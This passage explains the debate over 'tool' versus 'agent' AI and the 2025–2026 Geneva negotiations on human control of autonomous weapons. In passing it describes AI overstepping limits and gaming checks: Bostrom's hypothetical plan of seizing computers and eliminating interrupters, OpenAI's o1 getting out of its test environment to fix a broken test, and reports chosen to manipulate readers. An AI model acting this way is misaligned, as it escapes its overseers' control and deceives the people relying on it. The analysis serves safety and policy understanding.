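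Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and of other actions that would do well. An agent carries out A. Programmers can build either one if they can separate the calculation from the step after it, which Karnofsky thought was possible with nearly all modern software. He wanted the tool to be the default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Such a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't include bringing about an outcome.

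Karnofsky also answered two objections. Some people thought a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and explain what further data would help, and that people could stop reviewing some steps once experience showed those steps were safe. Others expected developers to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He thought this called for security measures against those developers, since anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory too.

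Karnofsky's tool puts a person in the loop for every action, but her control over the outcome depends on what she can learn from the display. His critics focused their objections on this point.

### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that users may have to take a tool's recommendations on faith. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. Or a program might propose a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer when nobody can verify that the protein folds as the program predicts.

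Yudkowsky thought that requiring plans to be understandable would bring back the danger, because the software would have to choose among explanations by their effect on the reader. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that he will certainly die soon. In despair he ends his life, so the disease is gone at no cost. If the programmers score explanations by outcome instead of accuracy, the program may output a falsehood because a reader who believes it will bring about the desired outcome. Yudkowsky concluded that the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English" until someone turns it into mathematics.

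The example depends on software that chooses a report for the effects the report will have. In Google Maps, by contrast, one part finds the route and another draws it. Karnofsky's separation therefore holds as long as a simple display is enough. It becomes hard to maintain when the plan is too complicated to draw, because someone or something then has to decide what to leave out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern relays Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may omit the drawback people would care about most, or present the plan in the most attractive light. This can happen without deception, and a user who reads only the summary approves a plan she hasn't seen in full.

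Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally waits for human approval. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Developers ask for human approval when it is worthwhile, and often it isn't. He admitted he had made little progress in specifying what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion. Article 36 put much the same question to the British government a year later.

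### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the proposal beside its alternatives in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He distinguished four types of system:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-term aims in the world.
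- A tool is software that nobody designed to pursue goals.

For example, an oracle would answer a town's question about which bus timetable cuts waiting times. A genie would introduce the timetable when told to, and a sovereign would run the buses year after year. A tool would be a better version of the scheduling software the town already has.

Oracles are comparatively easy to isolate from the world, and some of their answers are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. But Gwern lists several dangers that Bostrom saw in them. An oracle's answers might steer people towards easy and useless questions, or towards changes that make the world simpler to predict. Even an oracle that works as intended and stays fully under its operator's control could give her enormous power to use against other people.

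Bostrom objects to tools because programmers increasingly specify what counts as success and let software search for a solution, which may meet the criterion in a way nobody intended. He recounts an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without a component that seemed indispensable. The program found a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up a signal from nearby computers. The program had no aims beyond its scoring rule, and few people would call it an agent.

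A more capable program might also plan the search itself, including where to look first, what data to collect, and how much computing power to use. In the passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom imagines a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt, which would be disastrous if the software carried it out. He therefore thought the safety of a tool "may be illusory", and that it could be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see which criteria determine its output.

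The two problems call for different precautions. An engineer can inspect a strange circuit before using it, if she can understand it. She can't review the search plan first, because the software acts before it has a result to show her. It can do so only if it can reach other machines or people during the search, so cutting off this access would do more than asking for approval at the end.

*Tools want to become agents* adds an argument that applies even when the tool only displays plans. A user might ask for the best plan she can carry out with the resources she controls, which include the AI itself. If the AI is unusually good at getting things done, the best plan may be to let it act. She can refuse, but she would be rejecting the plan the tool ranked highest.

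### Would agents drive out tools?

The word "want" in the title of Gwern's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" is a figure of speech. Gwern argues that competition gives developers who begin with a tool reasons to turn it into an agent, whatever the software is like inside.

Half of the argument for removing human approval is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of every trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process. A competitor that removes the person doesn't have this limit. The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, players at first chose most of the moves themselves, but they contributed less as the programs improved. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Customers also mostly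 want the result, as when they ask for directions because they want to get somewhere.

The other half of Gwern's argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A program does better if it can choose which parts of the input to examine, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. Suppose a program must find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. With randomly placed examples, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can request the label at the midpoint of the remaining stretch each time, ten are enough, because ten halvings divide the line into 1,024 parts. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which learned from records of human Go games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also always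 decline to act, so in principle it can match any tool.

The economic half of Gwern's argument is the stronger one. It applies most where speed matters and mistakes do little damage, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents elsewhere. The half about intelligence uses the word "agent" very broadly. A program that picks its next training example affects a training run, but that doesn't give it access to a bank account. A developer could use nearly every technique in the essay to build a product that only displays options.

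Gwern replies that no firm line separates a program from its surroundings. Drivers follow Google Maps, traffic shifts, and the new traffic becomes data. If the company also tests variations to increase use, the tool is adjusting its output according to what people do with it. Gwern calls it a "secret agent". Karnofsky's description was accurate for one user asking for one route, but it leaves out how the company uses data and tests to change the tool's output.

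In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler forecast that advanced AI would take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, including services that help to develop other services. One might write code, another test it and a third look for security flaws, with no single system pursuing a long-term goal. As Gwern summarises the report, narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler did not dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that their importance was "assumed, not debated". However, a customer can connect the services, and three bounded programs that pass work to one another until a goal is met may behave much like one agent.

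As of 2026, the economic prediction looks correct. Leading developers build and sell AI agents that write software, handle correspondence and make purchases. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain that users want agents and selling them makes business sense. Drexler was also partly right, since a typical AI agent is a language model that calls on separately built programs.

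The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is close to how Gwern defined training a tool. Developers then made the models better at long tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Gwern points out that the early model GPT-3 could imitate agents convincingly after text prediction alone. This supports his argument that tools easily turn into agents, but it also shows that a system can gain broad ability before anyone gives it the means to act.

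The spread of agents shows that voluntary restraint did little to prevent their use, as both Gwern and Karnofsky's opponents expected. It doesn't settle whether agents are safe. A company gains from a faster product and usually bears only part of the harm to others, so agents could sell well even if Karnofsky was right about the danger.

### Telling a tool from an agent

All these arguments assume that we can tell which systems are agents. The best-known test is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which counts something as an agent if assuming that it has a goal helps us predict its behavior. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it is trying to capture our queen. But the test depends on what an observer finds useful, and it can be too generous. It could count a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly as an agent with the goal of stopping the water, though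 nobody thinks the rock has that goal.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents by experiment rather than by usefulness. It defines them as systems that would change how they choose actions if those actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it stays the same when the pipe gets wider. A profit-seeking firm is one, because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them.

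Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. By making such changes one at a time and seeing which of them alter the mouse's choice, a researcher can work out what the mouse decides and what it is after.

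A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater when the room is cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the learned behaviour is fixed once training stops, but the training process would have produced different behaviour in a different environment.

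The same reasoning applies to chess programs, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win. A program that reads the rules from a file and searches ahead would start playing for stalemate once someone edited the file. A program that had learned its moves under the old rules, and doesn't search, would keep avoiding stalemate when ahead until someone retrained it. The searching program meets the causal criterion even if it only displays its preferred move, yet Karnofsky counted the chess program Rybka as a tool. His distinction depends on who carries out the move, while the causal criterion depends on how the program chooses it. *AGI isn't just a technology* places a chess program low on a spectrum of agency, which seems right for a different reason, since the program can only make chess moves.

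A chatbot is harder to classify as a tool or an agent. If a user mentions that her screen-reading software garbles tables, the chatbot will probably switch to sentences, adapting to the change she described in how its output works for her. If nobody mentions the problem, it will keep producing tables. Training may also count as adaptation, since the developer would have ended up with a blunter chatbot if the people who rated its answers had preferred blunt ones. The classification therefore depends on whether we examine the fixed model, the model in a conversation, or the model together with the company that trained it.

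A coding agent passes more easily, because it receives information about the effects of its actions while it works. When a command that used to install a package now fails, the agent reads the error and tries another way. The system that adapts consists of the model, the program that runs it in a loop and the computer that returns the results. Without the loop, it is a chatbot that writes code. Even with the loop, the agent won't adapt to a change it can't detect, such as a backup command that reports success but saves nothing.

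Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the researcher includes, and that a coarser choice may affect whether she finds an agent at all. For example, earlier researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues drew the causal diagram in more detail. If the developers build the user model from past clicks, then a change in how people's opinions respond to content changes the model and, through it, what the system recommends. On that analysis, the recommender does influence people in a goal-directed way, although it had looked safe in the simpler diagram.

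The claim that an AI system is "only a tool" is incomplete until the speaker specifies which parts of the system she means. When assessing human control, it is usually safest to include the training process and the company's updates, because they could introduce a goal nobody wrote down.

### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for AI without agency comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, on how far the system pursues goals, and on "affordances", the range of things it can do. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but have almost no affordances. Bengio and colleagues want to build AI that is intelligent but does not pursue goals.

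Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain its data and estimate the probability that an answer is true. They foresee it helping scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem that a predictor might acquire goals by accident. A model that learns to continue human writing may learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. The design therefore records most text as a fact about who said what. For example, "The reactor is safe" is recorded as "the operator said the reactor is safe", and the system has to estimate separately whether that is true.

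Training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the developers score the predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data and never on what happened after people used its predictions. This answers Yudkowsky's worry that programs might choose reports for their effects. The predictor can forecast that a report would cause panic, but its training does not reward it for causing or preventing panic.

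The paper's main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would lead to serious harm even with a safety check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose untrained, randomly generated predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error. *R* is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is largest, and *C* is the most that training can multiply such a share. In an invented example where *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many false assurances that are consistent with each other, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal that favours harm. The inequality is a theorem given its assumptions, but the claim that *R* and *C* are small has not been proven,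 and nobody has yet measured either for a full-sized system.

The paper acknowledges that its result doesn't cover honest mistakes from lack of data, malicious users, planted text that hijacks a system, or agents built on top of the predictor. It also concedes that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words. The 2025 paper had explained that someone could easily undo the design by asking the system what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. A malicious user can therefore recombine Karnofsky's two steps as easily as they can be separated.

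When Scientist AI is used as a check on agents, people exercise control by setting limits in advance. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the benefits, the harms and its own uncertainty, and the surrounding system allows the patch only if the estimates fall within those limits. This is another form of the prior control that van Diggelen described for weapons. It is better than asking a tired supervisor to judge every patch, but she now relies on a probability that she can't check any better than the patch, so her understanding has to come from tests of the predictor.

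*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block all dangerous programs and allow all harmless ones. A guardrail can still be cautious and block some harmless programs too. The Scientist AI design takes this approach, and somebody has to decide how much useful work to give up for safety.

### Other positions today

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, want governments to limit which AI systems can be built. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would prohibit that combination. A system with only one or two of these properties can still be a tool, such as a superhuman protein-folding program or a car that drives itself. Tegmark describes tool AI as AI that people can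 control and use for specific goals. Tools are controllable by this definition, so the difficulty is in showing that a given system qualifies as one.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risk to people grows as users give up control. They rank systems by how much a program decides, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code by itself. They oppose building systems at the top of this scale but accept those in the middle if people keep real means of control, which makes their proposal easier to follow than a ban on all agents. However, most products now on sale fall in the middle, where Mitchell and her colleagues recommend care without saying how much.

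Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can keep AI a tool without a technical breakthrough or drastic laws. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. They would keep control through ordinary engineering measures such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a program may access. In their sense, AI is a tool as long as institutions keep it under human control, so even software that Karnofsky would have called an agent can be a tool. Their case depends on AI spreading slowly, because if firms hand over decisions faster than they learn to supervise them, human control may become nominal.

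Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can choose to build docile tools at all. They argue that training a system to succeed at harder tasks makes it more driven and more like an agent. They mention OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, though one incident can't establish a trend.

Others accept agents and try to make them safer. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* regards tool AIs as probable components of AGI that follows instructions and that people can debug. An agent with a predictor at its core might be easier to correct than one trained as a whole to pursue rewards. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that it might be better to develop agents early, while the planners are still weak, because language models already plan well and any later agent could use their plans at once.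 This assumes that nobody can prevent agents from arriving, which Karnofsky would have disputed in 2012, and that early agents would teach people enough to justify the risk, which remains a guess.

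## What states have agreed in the weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which they adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but the convention has no protocol on them. In September 2026 the member states agreed on a detailed, non-binding text about these weapons and the control people need to have over them. In November they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument that might be binding.

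### How consensus works

The convention's 128 members decide these questions without a vote. The chair proposes a text, and the meeting adopts it unless a state objects, so delegates spend much of their time looking for wording that everyone can tolerate. Because nothing changes if they fail to agree, a state that wants weak rules has more bargaining power than one that wants strong rules.

Russia used this power at the annual meeting in November 2023 by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. According to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, the meeting lost more than a day and had to work informally, with observers and campaigners shut out of much of it. The coalition had complained in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* that a handful of states blocked the majority at the 2021 Review Conference.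 That conference produced only a mandate for ten more days of meetings.

Members who find the CCW talks too slow can negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The CCW talks include all three, but give each of them a veto.

### From expert meetings to a rolling text

Informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, when the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, under which people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But the principles provide for "human-machine interaction", not human control over each attack. This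 interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, such as an officer approving every shot or an engineer testing the software five years earlier.

States also disagreed about what kind of document they were working towards. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, a later chair's summary listed three options: a binding treaty, a political declaration containing principles such as human control, and a technical document compiling existing law. The 2023 mandate left the choice open. Under it, the group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so governments that opposed any treaty could still help draft elements that might be used in one.

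Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, revised a draft known as the "rolling text" after each round of comments. The July 2024 version, quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), dealt with control and human judgement in separate sentences. It described control as "needed to uphold compliance with international law" and human judgement as "essential". Later versions joined the two in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 draft would have banned weapons that operate without such judgement and control.

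Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records two arguments over the phrase in 2025. The US delegation objected that humanitarian law doesn't require human control, and the British replied that control is essential for complying with the law. Both can be right, because no article of the Geneva Conventions mentions human control of machines, but a commander who can't control what a weapon does can hardly take precautions to protect the civilians near it.

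The other argument was about the phrase "context-appropriate". In den Bosch asked delegations whether people always had to exercise judgement and control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether in some contexts they could do so indirectly, for example before the weapon starts selecting targets. If indirect control were enough, the phrase would cover van Diggelen's prior control, in which people give instructions in advance.

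### What the December 2025 draft asked of a commander

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology. It must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to perform any of those tasks. A subparagraph adds that a system still counts even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

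At least on paper, this settles the 2013 dispute between Article 36 and the British government, whose ministers treated setting parameters as a form of human control. It also answered an objection from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The ICRC had feared that the word "identify" might limit the definition to weapons able to write their own target profiles, which would leave out many existing ones. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how the chair adopted ICRC wording to solve the problem.

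The control clause then provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. States "should ensure" this through five measures. Take again the commander who wants to send loitering munitions over a valley for an afternoon to destroy air-defence radars:

- **Chain of command.** A person has to assess the legal obligations, especially those raised by the machine's selection of targets, and give due regard to ethical considerations. The commander can't leave the legal assessment to software.
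- **Limits on the operation.** The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. She might release three munitions, each good for one strike, to look only for radars, only in this valley and only for two hours.
- **Fixed parameters.** The system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, even by learning during the flight. If the munitions find no radars, they can't start on radio masts or fly to the next valley.
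- **A way to stop.** People must be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it must destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **Perimeter and targets.** The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects. The radars qualify, but a village bus that soldiers borrowed that morning would not, at least on the ICRC's reading of the clause.

The early debate lacked limits on area, duration and number of engagements, so a state could have called a whole campaign one "attack". The draft includes these limits but sets no figures, so two hours over a valley and two weeks over a province would both count as limits.

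The "and/or" in the fourth measure means that a munition that destroys itself after nine hours complies even if nobody can call it off sooner. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept this as meaningful control.

The draft prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. But since November 2024 it has dropped the outright ban on weapons without human judgement and control. Instead, states "should" ensure control through measures given as examples.

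The draft clearly treats an autonomous weapon as a tool rather than an agent. Humanitarian law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", and people remain responsible throughout the weapon's life. States should also provide understandable interfaces, train operators in the system's limits, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". These provisions are meant to help operators understand the system. Roff and Moyes argued that a person who presses the button without such understanding isn't exercising control.

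*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that observers criticized the draft in January 2026 for recommending legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them, and for dropping earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Some also objected to the word "significantly" in the measure on mission parameters, and to a clause that let states keep weapons for training and developing countermeasures even if they could not lawfully use them.

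### The last week of negotiation

At the March 2026 session, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Good faith and care describe a person's attitude, and a commander could show both without knowing what her munitions would hit. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak. Pakistan answered the American point about existing law by arguing that states should ask whether a safeguard can deal with present weapons, not whether its wording already appears in humanitarian law.

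The July draft report restored some of the provisions that observers had found missing. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. However, the draft no longer included the limit to military objects. The ICRC urged states to put that limit back and keep everything else.

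The final session opened on 31 August with thirty hours of meeting time left. A member of a Korean peace group writes in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews that the wording of the control clause changed during the week from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement".

Egypt objected that control means little without judgement. Its delegate argued that if control came first, a state could claim to comply merely by fitting the machine with a safety device. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted judgement first. The United States led the other side, which included the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea.

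The new word order changes what "human" describes as well as the emphasis. The adjective naturally covers both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only "judgement" in "control and human judgement", so a timer or an electronic fence could supply the control. The text no longer even implies "human control", a phrase the Americans had refused in March.

The reversed order stayed, but Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence after pushing for it for several days. Under it, however anyone exercises control, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" for compliance with humanitarian law, and to implement them in practice. This answers most of Egypt's objection. A self-destruct timer might count as control, but the commander must still decide whether a timer is enough over this valley, and do more if it isn't. However, she could do all of that before launch.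 The sentence, as OhmyNews reproduces it, doesn't require anyone to judge the attack again once the munitions are in the air.

Delegations also disagreed about where to put the word "specific". The definition excludes weapons that strike only a target, or a "specific group of targets", chosen by people. Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the ICRC wanted "group of specific targets". Pakistan's delegate feared that a state could treat a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, as a specific group. A weapon that used that profile to select whom to attack would then fall outside the definition.

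The six lost, but the chair put a narrow reading of the phrase on record before the report was adopted. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the Friday session, he said it means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. The definition covers a system that itself selects which objects within a category to strike. OhmyNews therefore goes too far in concluding that the wording leaves the way open to indiscriminate killing.

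On this reading, firing several missiles at one chosen line of tanks doesn't count as using an autonomous weapon, which matches how Amoroso and Tamburrini classed that case. The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for, so a manufacturer can't avoid the definition by calling a weapon's autonomous mode secondary.

By Friday the talks had moved into private. The chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device for letting a meeting run past its deadline. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date of adoption is 4 September.

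### What happened to the requirement of control

The word "meaningful" had already been dropped by the December 2025 draft. The loss was small in itself, because neither "meaningful" nor "context-appropriate" comes with a threshold. But "meaningful" sets a minimum that applies everywhere, so a person who approves strikes without understanding them fails to meet it in any setting. "Context-appropriate" requires only as much control as the setting calls for, and a government can argue that some settings call for very little.

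The cuts of September 2026 did more damage. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Roff and Moyes had listed much the same qualities first among their elements of control. The commander needs predictability to make the judgement that Ireland and Norway secured, and investigators may be unable to find out whose decision sent the munition to the wrong place if the system isn't traceable.

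The revised draft weakens the requirement that weapons be understood. The December draft called for states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limits "are understood". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair introduced the revised draft on 3 September and said that, because understanding is difficult to ensure, the text would instead ensure that the weapon can be understood. This is the weaker reading of the tracing condition, which a commander could satisfy by having a manual without having read it.

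The duty to consider ethics was also removed. It was the only part of the control clause to reflect that an attack may be lawful and still wrong, although in practice it required only "due regard", which no tribunal could have measured.

Human Rights Watch reports that the text lost its references to design and development, and this has more practical consequences. A commander can limit where and how long a munition flies, but only engineers can make its image classifier recognise a hospital, and they have to do that years earlier. A text that concentrates on use therefore puts most of the burden on commanders, who are least able to change the weapon.

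The chair had already removed a clause against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" would have weakened duties that states already have. He suggested that the clause might return in later negotiations. Germany, Austria, Ireland, Chile, New Zealand, Belgium and Brazil recorded their regret at the removal.

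The legal standard also became narrower. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Panama had argued during the session that other branches of law also apply in armed conflict. The chair described the standard a little more broadly. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the purpose of the control requirement was compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict".

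Some of the December measures appear to have survived. The chair told the same committee that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement and lists relevant measures. Turkey's closing statement discusses a paragraph on mission parameters, so the measures seem to include a limit on what the weapon may change by itself. It is less clear how much the measures require, because states read them differently. South Korea, for instance, took the safeguards as examples that a state may choose from according to its circumstances.

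Turkey went further in the statement it read into the record on 4 September. It declared that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and don't require constant direct human control of a weapon. Turkey reads the word "must" in the text as restating each state's existing obligations. Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the text doesn't bind it to that treaty's duty to take precautions in attack.

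Turkey's reading of the report doesn't bind the other 127 states. But the report has no legal force of its own, and its supporters accepted this too. France and Portugal both reminded the other delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty. For now, the report is legally useful mainly as evidence of how states interpret existing rules. Turkey's statement weakens that evidence because it shows that at least one state agreed to the text on condition that it changed nothing.

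### The argument over a treaty

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues for new law, starting from the point that people who use these weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Existing law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to limit harm, but it doesn't state how much a commander must know about a weapon that picks its own targets. The ICRC proposes adding two rules.

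One rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is protected from attack, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could be trusted to spare him. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but not after they get off. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, so a weapon that attacks only tanks is less likely to hit something that became civilian after launch.

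These rules would give the commander less to judge. She wouldn't have to guess whether her munitions can recognise a surrender, because she couldn't use them to target people. Other states could also check compliance with such a ban more easily than with a standard such as "context-appropriate", though they would still need to know what targets a weapon's software was programmed to find.

Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Austria says that without common rules each government will interpret the law for itself. At the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 belong to the CCW, a majority of the convention's parties.

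Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence. It told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. Russia described human control as important for compliance, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and that it sought flexibility on human judgement even in a non-binding text.

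Russia is right that the law already applies, and nobody in the talks disputes this. If autonomous weapons do prove more accurate than soldiers, a broad ban could also lead to more civilian deaths. But under Russia's approach, it is unclear how anyone would notice a breach. When each government decides what control means, a state can meet its own definition with the self-destruct timer alone, and other states have no agreed text to cite against it.

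A strict treaty might mainly bind states that would have shown restraint anyway, because the countries most likely to build these weapons are among those least likely to sign. Such a treaty could still influence manufacturers and allies, but the talks have produced no evidence of how much.

### The compromise of November 2026

Members of the UN General Assembly vote, so it can express a majority's view when the CCW can't. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. Only about 100 countries backed legally binding rules at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference the following month, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference has fewer members than the Assembly, but the difference in wording may also explain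 part of the gap, since an "instrument" need not be binding. Such Assembly resolutions put pressure on the CCW but can't compel it to negotiate.

The Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules. The conference settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", its Swiss president explained in a report by Yeni Şafak. A group of governmental experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

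Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The UN Secretary-General had wanted the treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots said the mandate was watered down. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

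The September text survived as a basis for further work and the main military powers are still taking part, which gives some grounds for optimism. But the 2023 mandate also asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and three years later states have again postponed deciding what that nature should be. Austria warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve what the last one left open. The new mandate does require a recommendation on legal status, but under the CCW's rules any one of the states that blocked the word "negotiate" can also block that recommendation.

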